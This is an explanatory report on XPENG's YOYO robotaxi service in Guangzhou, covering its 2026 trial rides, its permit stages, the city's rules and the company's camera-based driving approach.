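# XPENG YOYO: the robotaxi brand and its move toward public trials

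## What is a robotaxi, and how did XPENG come to build one?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. XPENG YOYO is the robotaxi business of XPENG, an electric-car maker in Guangzhou, southern China. The company adopted the name on 8 October 2026, after about nine months of testing on the city's roads. On 5 December it announced that the service would open to the public that month, according to IT Home's *小鹏悠游 Robotaxi 本月正式对公众开放，获 L4 级自动驾驶示范运营资质*.

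People often call robotaxis "driverless", a word that covers several different arrangements. An employee may sit behind the wheel, sit in another seat, or watch from an office. The arrangement determines who has to pay attention to the road and who is responsible for a mistake.

### One trip home

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. XPENG's business involves Level 2 (L2) and Level 4 (L4).

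When a driver in Guangzhou switches on her car's L2 system for the trip home, the car steers, keeps its distance from the vehicle in front and brakes at the lights. L2 is driver assistance, so she must supervise the car for the whole trip and brake if it fails to react to a cyclist. Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026) reported that 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had L2 functions by July 2026, according to Guo Shougang, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

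The next evening she leaves her car at home and orders an L4 robotaxi. Now she can sit in the back and fall asleep. The car does all the driving, and if it meets something that it can't handle, it has to reach a safe stop without human help. The responsibility for driving has passed from Ms Lin to the companies behind the car. (Whether the carmaker or the fleet's operator would pay for a crash is a question for local law.)

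An L4 car can drive itself only within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, areas, weather and hours for which its makers designed it or the authorities permit it. If Ms Lin lives outside the permitted area, the app should refuse her booking. If a storm breaks halfway home and the system can't cope with heavy rain, the car should pull over. El Balad's *إكس بينج تختبر سيارات أجرة ذاتية القيادة دون مُراقب خلف المقود*, an Egyptian news report on XPENG's tests, also warns that an L4 car cannot work without restriction on every road and in all weather and traffic.

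While a company is still testing, it puts a safety operator in the car, an employee who can intervene when the software makes a mistake. At first the operator sits in the driver's seat, so to Ms Lin the ride looks much like an ordinary taxi ride, except that the driver does very little. A car that needs an operator to intervene every few trips does not meet the requirements of L4, whatever its maker calls it. XPENG describes its robotaxi as "engineered to" L4 standards. That phrase describes the design, and judging how well the car meets those standards requires evidence.

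At a later stage, the company moves the operator out of the driver's seat. Chinese reports call this 主驾无人, "nobody in the main driving seat", which is more exact than the English "driverless" because an employee may still be sitting in the front passenger seat or in the back. XPENG announced on 25 November 2026 that it had begun carrying passengers with an empty driver's seat. It hopes to run the car with no safety employee on board in 2027.

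Suppose the car gets stuck behind a lorry unloading in a narrow street. In a remote takeover, a person elsewhere helps or controls the car over a network, perhaps by approving a path around the lorry. This gets Ms Lin home, but her safety can't depend on it, because networks fail. An L4 car must be able to stop safely without remote help.

### A carmaker with an earlier attempt behind it

XPENG was founded in 2014 and builds most of its cars in Guangzhou and nearby Zhaoqing. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. In 2025 it delivered 429,400 vehicles, more than twice as many as the year before, and took in 76.72 billion yuan, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Establishes Robotaxi Business Unit*. It still lost 1.14 billion yuan that year, though it made a profit in the last quarter. XPENG develops its own driver-assistance software, which has long been one of its selling points. The software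 in the cars it sells to private buyers is L2.

XPENG now wants to be known as a "physical AI" company rather than just a carmaker, according to The Standard's 2026 article *Chinese automaker Xpeng touts AI pivot in face of fierce competition*. Physical AI means software that acts in the world through a machine. XPENG's machines are cars, a humanoid robot called IRON and a range of flying vehicles. He Xiaopeng, XPENG's founder, chairman and chief executive, told investors in March 2026 that research spending on physical AI would rise from 4.5 billion yuan in 2025 to 7 billion in 2026.

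XPENG had tried to develop a robotaxi before YOYO, using its G9, an ordinary production SUV. Ren reported in *Chinese EV maker Xpeng passes autonomous driving test* that the G9 passed an autonomous-driving test on a closed site in October 2022, and that the company expected to start a robotaxi business in Guangzhou in 2023 and expand to other cities over the following two years. At the end of that October, XPENG received permission to test the G9 on public roads. XPENG (2022) emphasized that the car needed new software but no new hardware, which would keep costs down. In May 2023 the company obtained a permit to carry passengers in tests, and XPENG (2023) promised that anyone in Guangzhou's Huangpu District would be able to hail a G9 robotaxi through the messaging app WeChat in the second half of that year.

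It is unclear whether members of the public ever took those rides. Within a year, the company had stopped talking as if a robotaxi business were close. On 25 April 2024 Brian Gu, XPENG's vice chairman and co-president, told reporters at the Beijing auto show that "a real, full-fledged commercial operation" was more than five years away and that he expected a lot of testing in the meantime. He added that XPENG was not considering robotaxis in its sales planning, according to the CNBC report carried by NBC Chicago.

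Eighteen months later XPENG announced that it would launch robotaxis in 2026, and reporters asked Gu what had changed. "The tech is happening faster than we anticipated," he replied, in a CNBC report that Newsio (2025) reposted. He pointed to advances in AI and a large increase in computing power, which had made the company confident that robotaxis were near an "inflection point". A week earlier, according to ChinaEVHome's *XPeng to Unveil First Robotaxi Progress at Upcoming AI Day* (2025), he had said that rule-based driving systems, in which engineers write out what the car should do in each kind of situation, had "clear limitations", and that XPENG had made "transformational progress" since bringing in AI three years before.

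The adoption of AI can't by itself explain the change of mind. Three years before October 2025 is the autumn of 2022, so XPENG had already been working with AI for about eighteen months when Gu told reporters that the business was more than five years off. If Gu's account is right, the change must be due to how quickly the technology improved after April 2024, but he offered no measurements of that improvement.

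Competition may also have played a part, although Gu did not give it as a reason. By November 2025, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide were carrying the public in self-driving taxis in parts of China. Tesla, the rival XPENG is most often compared with, had started its own service in Texas that year.

Gu's 2024 forecast was about a full commercial operation, and five years from April 2024 runs to the spring of 2029. The company's plans changed a great deal in those eighteen months, but a trial service in one city at the end of 2026 doesn't prove him wrong.

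### The plan of November 2025, and what came of it

XPENG set out its new plan on 5 November 2025 at AI Day, its annual technology event. The company said the robotaxi industry suffered from small fleets, limited service areas and the high cost of converting cars after they left the factory. Its approach was to design the chips, software and car itself, and to build the robotaxi on its own production line. XPENG (2025) promised three robotaxi models and the start of trial operation in 2026. It also promised private buyers a related version called "Robo", with the same hardware as the robotaxi. XPENG said it would open a software development kit, a set of tools that lets other companies connect their services to the car. The first partner would be Amap, the mapping and ride-hailing app owned by Alibaba.

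XPENG got a road-test permit in January 2026 and set up a separate robotaxi business unit in March to handle everything from defining the product to testing and running it. On that month's earnings call, He Xiaopeng narrowed the date for pilot passenger rides to the second half of the year. The pilot was meant to test whether the technology worked, whether customers would accept it and whether it could make money.

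In April, Gu said XPENG would probably produce hundreds to thousands of robotaxis over the next 12 to 18 months, Reuters reported (Li and Carey, 2026). Even the upper end of that range is small for XPENG, which delivered an average of more than a thousand ordinary cars a day in 2025.

XPENG's first production robotaxi left the line in Guangzhou on 18 May. It is a version of the GX, the company's flagship SUV, which has three rows of seats and sells to private buyers in China from 399,800 yuan. XPENG (2026) called it the first robotaxi that a Chinese carmaker had mass-produced with technology developed entirely in-house. "Mass-produced" here means that the company builds the car in a factory, ready for use, and does not indicate how many it has made. XPENG has not disclosed the size of the test fleet.

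Employee rides began in July, and He Xiaopeng took the first one. He ordered a car through XPENG's own platform, and it picked him up and took him to his destination. XPENG's *From Smart EVs to autonomous vehicles* (2026) presented the trip as proof that the whole process worked, from booking to dispatch to drop-off, which one successful ride can reasonably show. A robotaxi company needs booking and dispatch systems as well as a car, and until July XPENG had been testing only the car.

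On 24 August, He Xiaopeng told investors that the robotaxi had completed more than 2,000 internal test orders in Guangzhou (Gasgoo, *XPENG Robotaxi completes over 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou*, 2026). If the count started when employee rides were announced on 10 July, this is about 45 rides a day, which a handful of cars could manage. It is harder to judge safety from this figure. By then, the company had also finished its remote takeover platform.

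By October, then, the promises of the previous November stood as follows.

| What XPENG promised in November 2025 | What existed in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Three robotaxi models in 2026 | One model, a version of the GX |
| Trial operation in 2026 | Employee rides since July; test places for outsiders, in stages, from 8 October |
| A software kit for partners, starting with Amap | Amap signed up; the kit still to come |

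XPENG has roughly kept to its plan for trial operation, within the year it named. IT Home relays the company's figure of 11 months from launching the business to getting a permit for demonstration operations, which let it carry passengers as a trial service. That figure is correct counting from November 2025, but counting from the G9's first road permit in October 2022, it took four years. The longer figure is probably the better guide to how long it takes a capable carmaker to get this far.

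Only one of the three YOYO models had appeared by October 2026, when *Xpeng names its robotaxi Yoyo* (2026), a report by the motoring site paultan.org, still described versions with five, six and seven seats as planned. The existing model shares its platform with a family SUV, which fits awkwardly with XPENG's statement of November 2025 that its robotaxi "was designed from the very beginning to be driverless". For now, the regular GX has one AI chip fewer than the robotaxi. At its AI Day in November 2026, XPENG said that a customised robotaxi called YOYO-01 would follow in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *XPENG Maps Out 2027 Robotaxi Launch*. He Xiaopeng said at the event, "We seriously underestimated the physical world," and named regulation, cost, safety and difficult roads as reasons full autonomy is slow to arrive.

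## What did XPENG launch in October 2026, and who can ride?

On the morning of 8 October 2026, XPENG announced on its official account that it had named its robotaxi business 小鹏悠游, or XPENG YOYO in English. It opened a booking app the same day and began offering test places to people outside the company. This gave other people in Guangzhou a chance to ride in the same version of the GX that employees had been riding in since July.

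### The name and the booking app

小鹏 (Xiǎopéng) is the company's name, and 悠游 (yōuyóu) means something like "wandering at leisure". According to IT Home, XPENG said the name describes a trip that leaves the passenger at ease. The company wanted an English name that people anywhere could read and pronounce, and YOYO also sounds much like yōuyóu. XPENG called YOYO the service's first step toward the rest of the world.

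Passengers book through 小鹏 YOYO 自动驾驶 ("XPENG YOYO Autonomous Driving"), a mini-programme that runs inside a larger app and needs no separate installation. To register, they need an invitation code from XPENG, according to the Italian technology site TuttoTech (2026).

XPENG hasn't explained how it chooses who gets a code. Codes are a sensible way to run a trial because they let a company add riders only as fast as it can support them. They also let it pick the riders. If the first codes went mainly to XPENG owners who like their cars, those riders' opinions of the robotaxi would be a poor guide to what the general public will think.

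### A ride from booking to drop-off

Suppose Ms Lin gets a code. She registers and orders a car in the mini-programme, and before she gets in she can set the cabin temperature, scent and style of music from her phone. TuttoTech reports that the car handles pickup and drop-off automatically. To pick her up, it must find a place near her where it can legally stop, wait there without blocking the street, and pull back out into traffic.

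*小鹏汽车Robotaxi内测第一单完成，CEO何小鹏“首吃螃蟹”* (实时速报, 2026) repeats XPENG's description of the car's interior. The windows have privacy glass, and passengers can recline in "zero-gravity" seats. A large screen comes down in front of the rear seats, on which they can follow the trip, watch a series or listen to music. They can also ask the voice assistant, 小P, to turn up the heating. TuttoTech adds that the seats give massages.

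This mostly describes a luxury SUV. Ms Lin would probably first want to know how long she'll wait, how far she'll have to walk to the car, and how often it brakes hard. XPENG has published nothing on these.

The fullest account of a trip comes from He Xiaopeng, who described the first employee ride in July. He wrote that he had ordered the car downstairs from the company's offices and that everything was "smooth all the way". He runs the company, so his account is very weak evidence of the ride's quality.

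Outside riders would be better sources, but they have published little. On 2 November, the car blogger 纯电星球News (2026) posted a video with a headline announcing that YOYO was open for trial rides in Guangzhou. This supports XPENG's account that it was letting people ride during the autumn. A passenger's written account of the wait, the route and what the employee in the car did would add far more.

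### Who could ride, and when

News reports have used "launch", "opening" and "driverless" for several different events between July and December. The Chinese term 内测, literally "internal testing", is also ambiguous. XPENG used it for the employee rides in July and again for the places it offered to outsiders in October. (Software companies also use it loosely, for what English speakers would call a closed beta.) The phrase "internal test" in a headline therefore doesn't by itself show whether the passengers worked for XPENG.

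This is how matters stood in early December 2026.

| Stage | Date | Who could ride | Who from XPENG was in the car | Happened or promised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee rides | From 9 July | Employees | Probably a safety operator at the wheel | Happened |
| Test rides for outsiders | Places on offer from 8 October | People with an invitation code | Probably a safety operator at the wheel | Happened, on a scale XPENG hasn't disclosed |
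| Trial service under a city permit | XPENG announced the permit on 26 October | Still people with a code | City rules put a safety operator at the wheel at first | XPENG has the permit; the date of the first ride under it is unclear |
| Rides with an empty driver's seat | XPENG announced them on 25 November | Unclear, probably invited riders | Nobody at the wheel; perhaps an employee in the front passenger seat | Happened, as a test |
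| Opening to the public | XPENG announced it on 5 December, for the same month | The public, on terms XPENG hasn't given | Unclear | Promised |
| Nobody from XPENG on board | 2027 | Unclear | Nobody | Target |

Reports disagree about when employee rides began. Beijing Business Today's *小鹏营收交付双增 盈利仍待规模兑现* (2026) puts the start in June. But in a post on 9 July, He Xiaopeng called himself the first user and wrote that testing had opened that day, and XPENG issued its own announcement on 10 July. July is almost certainly right, unless the newspaper was counting earlier trial runs. He Xiaopeng also wrote in his post that he hoped the company's internal users, people in Guangzhou and tourists visiting the city would all soon be able to call a car from their phones.

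**Invited outsiders.** Registration very probably opened on 8 October. iXBT Live's *XPENG испытывает роботакси без лидаров и цифровых карт* (2026) gives that date, and IT Home reported the mini-programme the same day. TuttoTech gives Monday 12 October, but it may have mistaken the date of a later article for the date of the event.

An employee very likely sat in the driver's seat on these October rides, ready to brake, though the evidence is indirect. Clubic's *Conduite autonome* (2026) reported in May that XPENG planned to run its pilot with a safety operator on board. In late November, XPENG announced that it had begun carrying passengers with an empty driver's seat, and presented this as new.

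The permit of 26 October changed what XPENG may do, but it didn't change who could ride in the trial service. Tesla Mag's *XPENG lance son robotaxi de niveau 4 à Canton*, which summarises the company's statement, reports that XPENG would keep admitting people by invitation code and would gradually widen its service area. The service covered only part of Guangzhou, and XPENG hasn't published a map of the area. The permit covers the whole city, which led some headlines to suggest that the service did too.

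The permit does change the purpose of the rides. In its delivery report for October, XPENG (2026) described a move from validating the technology to validating "real-world operational and business model" questions. That means the company now has to find out whether it can run a taxi service when orders arrive at awkward times and cars are in the wrong part of town, and whether the service could make money. City rules let permit holders charge fares, according to Toyo Keizai (2026), a Japanese business magazine carrying reporting by China's Caixin. It is unclear whether YOYO's invited riders pay anything.

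On the morning of 25 November, XPENG announced that it had begun 主驾无人载客体验, roughly a "passenger experience with nobody in the driver's seat", IT Home reported. That afternoon, at the company's AI Day, He Xiaopeng described it more modestly, saying XPENG had recently begun "testing" with an empty driver's seat and planned to start demonstration operation that way at the end of the year (smoothY蓝波, 2026, *何小鹏回应Robotaxi主驾无人载客*, posted with a video). So the rides announced in November were tests with passengers in the car, and the trial service, if it was running at all, still had somebody at the wheel.

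XPENG's Chinese wording refers only to the driver's seat, but English reports are less precise. Global Times wrote that the rides had "no driver sitting in the front seat", which a reader could easily take to mean that both front seats were empty. *主驾连安全员都没有，小鹏Robotaxi坐起来真的安全吗？* (车友歇脚处, 2026) is the only source that describes the front passenger seat. It says that a safety operator sat there and that riders still came by invitation. The safety operator is plausible, because XPENG doesn't expect to take its staff out of the car until 2027. But the article is labelled as AI-generated from public information, and XPENG hasn't confirmed the detail.

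TuttoTech reports that Guangzhou had cleared the car to drive on certain roads with no safety staff on board. iXBT Live describes what looks like the same approval, which it dates to August, as permission to test without a safety driver *behind the wheel*. iXBT Live's version fits better, because XPENG would hardly have presented an empty driver's seat as its big news in November if it had already been running cars with no staff in them.

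In the Global Times report, He said the service had gone from having an operator behind the wheel to running without one "in just eight months". That matches the time from the start of regular road testing in January to the first road tests with an empty driver's seat, around August or September. Passengers came later, and the announcement on 25 November was about ten months after January, which is still quick.

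### How many rides, and how many cars?

On XPENG's 24 August earnings call, He Xiaopeng put the number of test orders at more than 2,000. TuttoTech, iXBT Live and the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, in *Роботаксито Yoyo превръща изкуствения интелект в шофьор!*, all report more than 2,200, and the first two say employees took part. The figures are compatible, and the larger one may be a later count. But none of the three outlets attributes it to a named person at XPENG, so the earnings call figure is better sourced.

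The bigger problem is that both are old. Employees took those first 2,000 rides at about 45 a day, if the count began in July. At that rate, the total would have reached about 4,000 by 8 October and passed 5,500 by the middle of November. Yet when XPENG discussed its third-quarter results on 16 November, the figure was still "more than 2,000", according to *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布* (黄, 2026), a report for the business news outlet Yicai. XPENG was probably repeating its August number, though rides may instead have slowed sharply just as it began inviting the public. XPENG has published no count of rides by outsiders, and nobody can work one out from these totals.

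Reports also seem to disagree on the size of the fleet. iXBT Live wrote in October that XPENG hadn't disclosed it, and Tesla Mag noted that the statement of 26 October gave no number of vehicles. But CNA's *China's Xpeng targets overseas robotaxi trials next year*, based on an interview with Brian Gu in Singapore, reports "close to 100 vehicles" in the Guangzhou pilot. Most likely, Gu gave CNA a number that XPENG had left out of its written announcements. CNA doesn't present the figure as a quotation, so it's uncertain exactly what Gu was counting. He may have meant every robotaxi XPENG was testing in the city, including cars that never carry passengers.

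The best available estimate of the fleet's size is about 100 cars. If all of them had been on the road in July and August, 45 rides a day would mean that each car averaged less than one ride every two days. That is too few to sustain a taxi business, but XPENG wasn't running one yet. Most of the cars may have been on test drives without passengers, or may have joined the fleet after August. Either way, having 100 cars doesn't mean that XPENG has experience running 100 taxis.

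It is also well short of the production Gu forecast in April, though the earliest deadline he gave is in spring 2027.

### The promised opening in December

XPENG celebrated its twelfth anniversary on 5 December with a family day at its Guangzhou technology park. Robotaxis brought long-serving employees and their relatives to the party, and He Xiaopeng told the guests that YOYO would open to the public that month. IT Home (2026), reporting on 6 December, described the opening as still to come and gave no date or terms.

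The public service hadn't begun when XPENG gave rides on 5 December. The passengers were XPENG families whom the company had invited to its own event. IT Home didn't report who, if anyone, was in the driver's seats.

XPENG has made two separate promises for the end of 2026: that the public will be able to ride, and that demonstration operation with an empty driver's seat will begin in some areas. The company could keep both without letting the public ride in a car with an empty driver's seat. For instance, it could open the ordinary service to everyone and reserve the cars with an empty driver's seat for people with codes. A resident who books a YOYO on the first day may well find somebody at the wheel.

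"Open to the public" could itself mean several things. The most natural reading is that XPENG will drop the invitation codes, so that anyone can register and order a car. It could also mean that the company will accept applications from anyone and then work through a waiting list, which would feel much like the present arrangement to most of the people on it. XPENG hasn't said which it has in mind. Nor has it published:

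- the fare, or whether there will be one
- the streets or districts the cars will serve
- the hours of service, and whether cars will run in heavy rain
- how many people have received codes
- where the employee will sit

Ms Lin would need most of this before she could rely on YOYO to get home from work. She couldn't use a service that ran only from ten to four around a suburban business park, even if it was open to the public. It's also unclear who will run the service in the long term. He Xiaopeng said on 25 November that YOYO would supply technology to partners and not be an operator, according to IT Home's *小鹏首款 Robotaxi 面向终端市场定制车型 YOYO-01 将于 2027 年发布*.

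The date calls for some caution because it's unclear whether XPENG ever kept its similar promise for the G9 in 2023. The company is in a much stronger position now, with a factory-built car, a working booking system and a permit. It has also kept to its May 2026 plan to begin the pilot in the second half of the year. XPENG looks quite likely to open a limited service before 31 December, but not one that most people in Guangzhou could use by then.

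XPENG plans to take the last employee out of the car in 2027, but its date has become a little vaguer. In May the company was aiming for "early 2027", and by August He Xiaopeng was saying only "next year". Candice Yuan, who runs the robotaxi business, told Caixin that she hoped to operate without a safety driver by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. She may have meant only emptying the driver's seat, which He has promised for the end of December, because Toyo Keizai's version of the report uses "safety driver" for the person behind the wheel. If so, her target allows a few weeks more than his.

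## What does Guangzhou's permit allow?

The permit XPENG announced on 26 October 2026 lets the company carry passengers in its robotaxis as a trial service, and Guangzhou's rules let it charge them. The permit doesn't by itself let XPENG leave the driver's seat empty on those rides. XPENG describes the permit as citywide, but the company will probably have to start in the outer parts of Guangzhou and build up a record before its cars can serve the centre.

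### Who sets the rules

Chinese cities issue robotaxi permits under a national framework, and Guangzhou issued XPENG's. Dinheiro Vivo's *China autoriza novos testes de condução autónoma à Xpeng e Volkswagen*, a Portuguese news report, attributes the permit to "China" rather than to the city.

*智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范*, a consultation draft of the national rules, distinguishes road tests from demonstrations. In a road test, a company tries out automated driving on designated stretches of public road. In a demonstration, the car carries people or goods on such stretches, also as a trial. Provinces and cities write the detailed rules.

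Guangzhou has two main sets of rules for "intelligent connected vehicles", the official Chinese term for cars with automated driving and network connections. The first took effect on 28 February 2025, according to *Pony.ai launches robotaxi routes in Guangzhou* (Qiu, 2025). It provides the legal basis for testing, trial services and commercial operation. In September 2025 the city added the second set, with more specific rules on managing road tests and demonstrations.

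Liu Bing, who heads the company that manages Guangzhou's public-transport data, said at a conference in September 2026 that companies first test, then demonstrate, then operate. He said this staged approach keeps the scale of the rollout in line with the city's ability to supervise it (蒋, 2026, *从载人到载物，广州以监管创新激活无人驾驶装备产业*).

Guangzhou had taken the same approach to where automated vehicles could drive in July 2021, when it opened pilot roads and areas in Nansha and Huangpu, two districts well outside the old centre, with Huadu to follow. China Daily's *Guangzhou OKs automatic driving in pilot zones* (2021) reported that automated driving would cover the entire city once conditions allowed. Yicai Global reported that the scheme would run in five phases by 2025.

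### What a company has to show

The best available guide to the entry requirements comes from Shantou, another city in Guangdong province. The list in Shantou's *道路测试与示范应用主体、驾驶人及车辆相关要求* follows the wording of the national draft closely, so Guangzhou's is probably similar, although it may ask for more. To test on Shantou's roads, an applicant must:

- be registered in China and work in a relevant field, such as making or testing vehicles
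- be able to pay compensation for injuries and damage
- have a procedure for evaluating its automated driving functions
- monitor its cars remotely in real time
- record, analyse and reconstruct what happened in an incident
- protect the cars and the monitoring platform against cyberattack

To run a demonstration, the applicant also needs a service plan. Several companies can apply together if at least one of them can run such a service and they agree in writing how to divide liability. If Guangzhou has the same rule, it would suit XPENG, which wants partners to run its fleets.

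Most of these requirements concern the company, but Guangzhou also measures the driving by the average distance a car covers in automated mode before a human takes over or the system disengages. Since 2023 the city has set a minimum for this distance in its catalogue of approved uses for automated vehicles. In 2025 the best result on what the city calls grade-three ordinary roads was 96,483.82 km, more than 65 times the previous year's best, according to Xinhua's *广州发布第三批示范应用场景目录* (2026). Several models passed 10,000 km.

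The catalogue sets standards that projects must meet to qualify for up to 10 million yuan of city money. It is unclear whether its minimum distance also applies to permits. The city didn't name the car with the best result, so the figure isn't evidence about XPENG's car.

### XPENG's three permits

XPENG has obtained a permit for each of the first three stages below. The table combines the city's rules, as news reports describe them, with XPENG's plans.

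| Stage | Who must be in the car | Passengers and fares | Where | XPENG's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road test with a safety operator | An operator in the driver's seat | Passengers with a passenger-test licence; fares unclear | Designated test roads | Permit in January 2026 |
| Road test with an empty driver's seat | Nobody at the wheel; perhaps an employee in another seat | Passengers, as a test; fares unclear | Certain roads in classes I, II and III | Permit in August 2026 |
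| Demonstration operation | At first, an operator in the driver's seat | Passengers and fares allowed | Set areas, starting with the outer ones | Permit announced on 26 October 2026 |
| Demonstration operation with an empty driver's seat | Nobody at the wheel | Passengers and fares allowed | Some areas | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Service with no staff on board | Nobody | Passengers and fares allowed | Unclear | Target for 2027 |

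The road-test permit from January allowed XPENG to begin regular L4 testing on public roads with an employee at the wheel. Carrying passengers is a further step. Guangzhou was the first city in China to license passenger-carrying tests, according to 蒋, and XPENG got such a permit for the G9 in 2023. Employees were riding in the GX from July 2026, more than three months before the demonstration permit, so XPENG presumably had similar permission for the new car, though the company timeline reported by IT Home doesn't include it.

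In August, the second permit let XPENG test on certain roads with no safety operator in the driver's seat, El Balad reports. TuttoTech's *Xpeng YOYO, il robotaxi senza LiDAR apre gli inviti ai test* (2026) adds that the approval covered roads of classes I, II and III, without explaining the classes. A class is a kind of road, so XPENG could have permission for all three and still be limited to a handful of streets in each.

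This stage probably depends heavily on people outside the car. Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026) describes it as "remote testing", and in 2020 or 2021 Guangzhou published what Liu called the country's first guidelines for testing remote driving. XPENG had finished its remote takeover platform by August, which fits the timing of this stage.

Under the demonstration permit, XPENG plans to collect data on how much of the day its cars are in use, how efficiently it dispatches them and what the service costs, according to *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026). It also expects to adjust pickup points and coordinate rides between districts.

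This permit didn't replace the August one, and XPENG's November rides with an empty driver's seat still counted as tests.

### Does "citywide" mean the whole city?

XPENG announced that it can run demonstrations 在广州全域, "across the whole of Guangzhou". 郑 (2026) takes this at face value in *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质*, a report for the business newspaper 21st Century Business Herald. He writes that XPENG's cars can carry passengers anywhere in Guangzhou, whereas most companies have permission only for parts of a city.

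The business magazine Caixin, in a report carried by Toyo Keizai, describes the rules differently. A company with a demonstration permit starts with a safety driver at the wheel and may carry passengers only in set areas. If it builds a record of safe, stable operation, the city lets it run without the safety driver. Its operating area can also grow in stages, from the suburbs to an intermediate zone and then to the centre.

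These accounts can both be right if the permit qualifies XPENG to operate throughout Guangzhou, but the city decides when it may enter each area. That is the more likely reading. "Citywide" would then refer to the area XPENG could eventually cover without applying for a new kind of permit.

Even the broadest permit wouldn't let a robotaxi use every street in Guangzhou, because the national draft limits demonstrations to designated roads. *场景供给再扩容，覆盖全赛道* (夏, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the city had opened 1,375 test roads, with a one-way length of about 2,662 km, in eight districts and the airport economic zone. Guangzhou has eleven districts, so a few months before XPENG's permit, some had no ordinary test roads. The city had also opened ten expressways, about 263 km in total.

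Guangzhou has treated full opening as a future goal. A draft policy from the city's industry bureau, *关于促进汽车产业加快发展的意见*, sets a target of opening the whole city to commercial automated driving by 2027, with 10,000 vehicles in service. In July 2026 Guangzhou had 966 automated vehicles in tests and demonstrations, including buses, street sweepers and heavy lorries.

XPENG's plans also suggest that the permit limits where its cars can drive. IT Home reports that demonstration operation with an empty driver's seat will begin only "in some areas". A cautious company might do this even with permission to drive everywhere, so the plans alone don't prove that the permit has such a limit.

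Other companies' experience suggests how the city centre might open. In February 2025 Pony.ai, an established robotaxi company, launched a demonstration line linking downtown areas with Baiyun Airport and Guangzhou South Railway Station. That May the city centre had eight round-the-clock automated routes, according to Guangzhou Daily's *Guangzhou Rolls Out 24/7 Autonomous Driving Network in City Center* (2025). One ran from Canton Tower to the South Station, and others connected the business district of Zhujiang New Town with the station and the airport. All eight ran between named points, so they didn't take passengers to ordinary residential streets.

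The permit may be useful outside Guangzhou. Since January 2026, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Foshan, Dongguan and Zhongshan have recognised one another's permits for tests and demonstrations. A company that qualifies in one city can register in another and begin demonstrations there without repeating the whole application, according to 聯合新聞網's *廣東智慧網聯汽車發展按下快速鍵 廣深等6市道路測試互認互通*. XPENG could therefore expand to Shenzhen fairly quickly, but its October announcement concerned only Guangzhou.

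### The Wuhan stoppage and the permit freeze

Between XPENG's first and second permits, China's robotaxi industry ran into trouble. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, a large city in central China. According to reports in April, the authorities had suspended new L4 permits. They were issuing permits again by July. An earlier pause came in 2024, the year of the drivers' protests.

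It is unclear exactly what failed. The cause was probably something the cars shared, such as their software or a connection to a central system, because a hundred cars are very unlikely to make separate driving mistakes at the same time.

A permit system based on the records of individual cars may not catch a failure they all share. A car can drive 50,000 km without a takeover and still depend on a server that could fail. Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but a hundred stopping together can block a large part of a city's road network. XPENG's robotaxis also share a remote takeover platform, and its Guangzhou fleet of close to 100 cars is about the size of the group that stopped in Wuhan.

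It is also unclear what regulators required of companies before lifting the freeze. Any new permit conditions would probably have applied to XPENG, because it obtained two permits after July. They might not have affected its January permit, which it already had when Baidu's cars stopped.

The freeze doesn't seem to have delayed XPENG much. Employee rides began in July, in line with the plan it had given beforehand. XPENG was fortunate in its timing, because it had its road-test permit more than two months before the freeze and spent part of the freeze finishing the first production car. A company that needed its first permit in May would have had to wait.

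A mandatory national safety standard that will clearly affect XPENG takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released it in the second half of 2026. It applies to automated driving at Level 4 and at Level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions but a human must be ready to take over. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The standard also covers when a car must abandon its trip and how it should then reduce the danger, the kind of behaviour that went wrong in Wuhan.

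A version of the standard already existed in September 2024, as a recommendation, so it isn't simply a response to Wuhan. Carmakers must now test their systems in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Verification has three parts: an assessment of the company, a review of its safety case (its documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and tests to confirm the results. XPENG was one of 18 vehicle manufacturers that helped draft the standard, so its contents shouldn't surprise the company.

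### What XPENG still needs for 2027

XPENG's three permits don't yet allow rides with no staff on board, its goal for 2027.

XPENG first has to start running the trial service with no one in the driver's seat. It aims to do this by the end of December, only 66 days after it announced the demonstration permit, which leaves little time to build up the record that Caixin describes. However, the city may count the earlier tests, and a large fleet can cover a lot of distance quickly. Automated vehicles in Guangzhou had logged 26.33 million km in about 1.42 million hours by July, an average of 18.5 km/h. At that speed, 100 cars driving ten hours a day would cover more than 1.2 million km in 66 days, though XPENG's cars may not have driven nearly that far.

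XPENG then needs permission to remove the last employee from the car. Caixin mentions only the removal of the safety driver behind the wheel, so Guangzhou may treat an employee in the passenger seat separately. If the city keeps to its usual order, XPENG would have to test cars with nobody on board before using them in the trial service. By early December, it had announced neither approval.

XPENG has promised rides with no staff on board in 2027 but hasn't said where, so it could meet that goal with a few cars on suburban roads, without permission to serve the city centre. It wouldn't need approval for full commercial operation either. Dinheiro Vivo describes the demonstration permit as one of the last stages before large-scale operation, so the 2027 rides would still be part of a trial.

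The national standard could matter more. It will not yet be in effect if XPENG removes its staff in the first half of 2027, but if the removal slips to the second half, the car may have to pass the new checks first. It is unclear how the standard will apply to robotaxis already running under city permits.

The local rules may also change. Guangdong is drafting a province-wide regulation on intelligent connected vehicles and scheduled a public hearing for 8 December 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国多地出台新政 加速布局高阶自动驾驶*. XPENG was due to attend, along with Pony.ai, its rival WeRide and the Guangzhou carmaker GAC.

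## How does the car drive without lidar or detailed maps?

XPENG's robotaxi drives mainly by camera. A large AI model uses the images to plan the car's path. Most robotaxi companies, including Pony.ai and WeRide, also fit lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Many also prepare high-definition maps in advance, showing the positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. XPENG uses neither, which probably makes the car cheaper, and easier to introduce in a new city. But the car's safety then depends heavily on how well its software judges distance from images.

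### The car and its sensors

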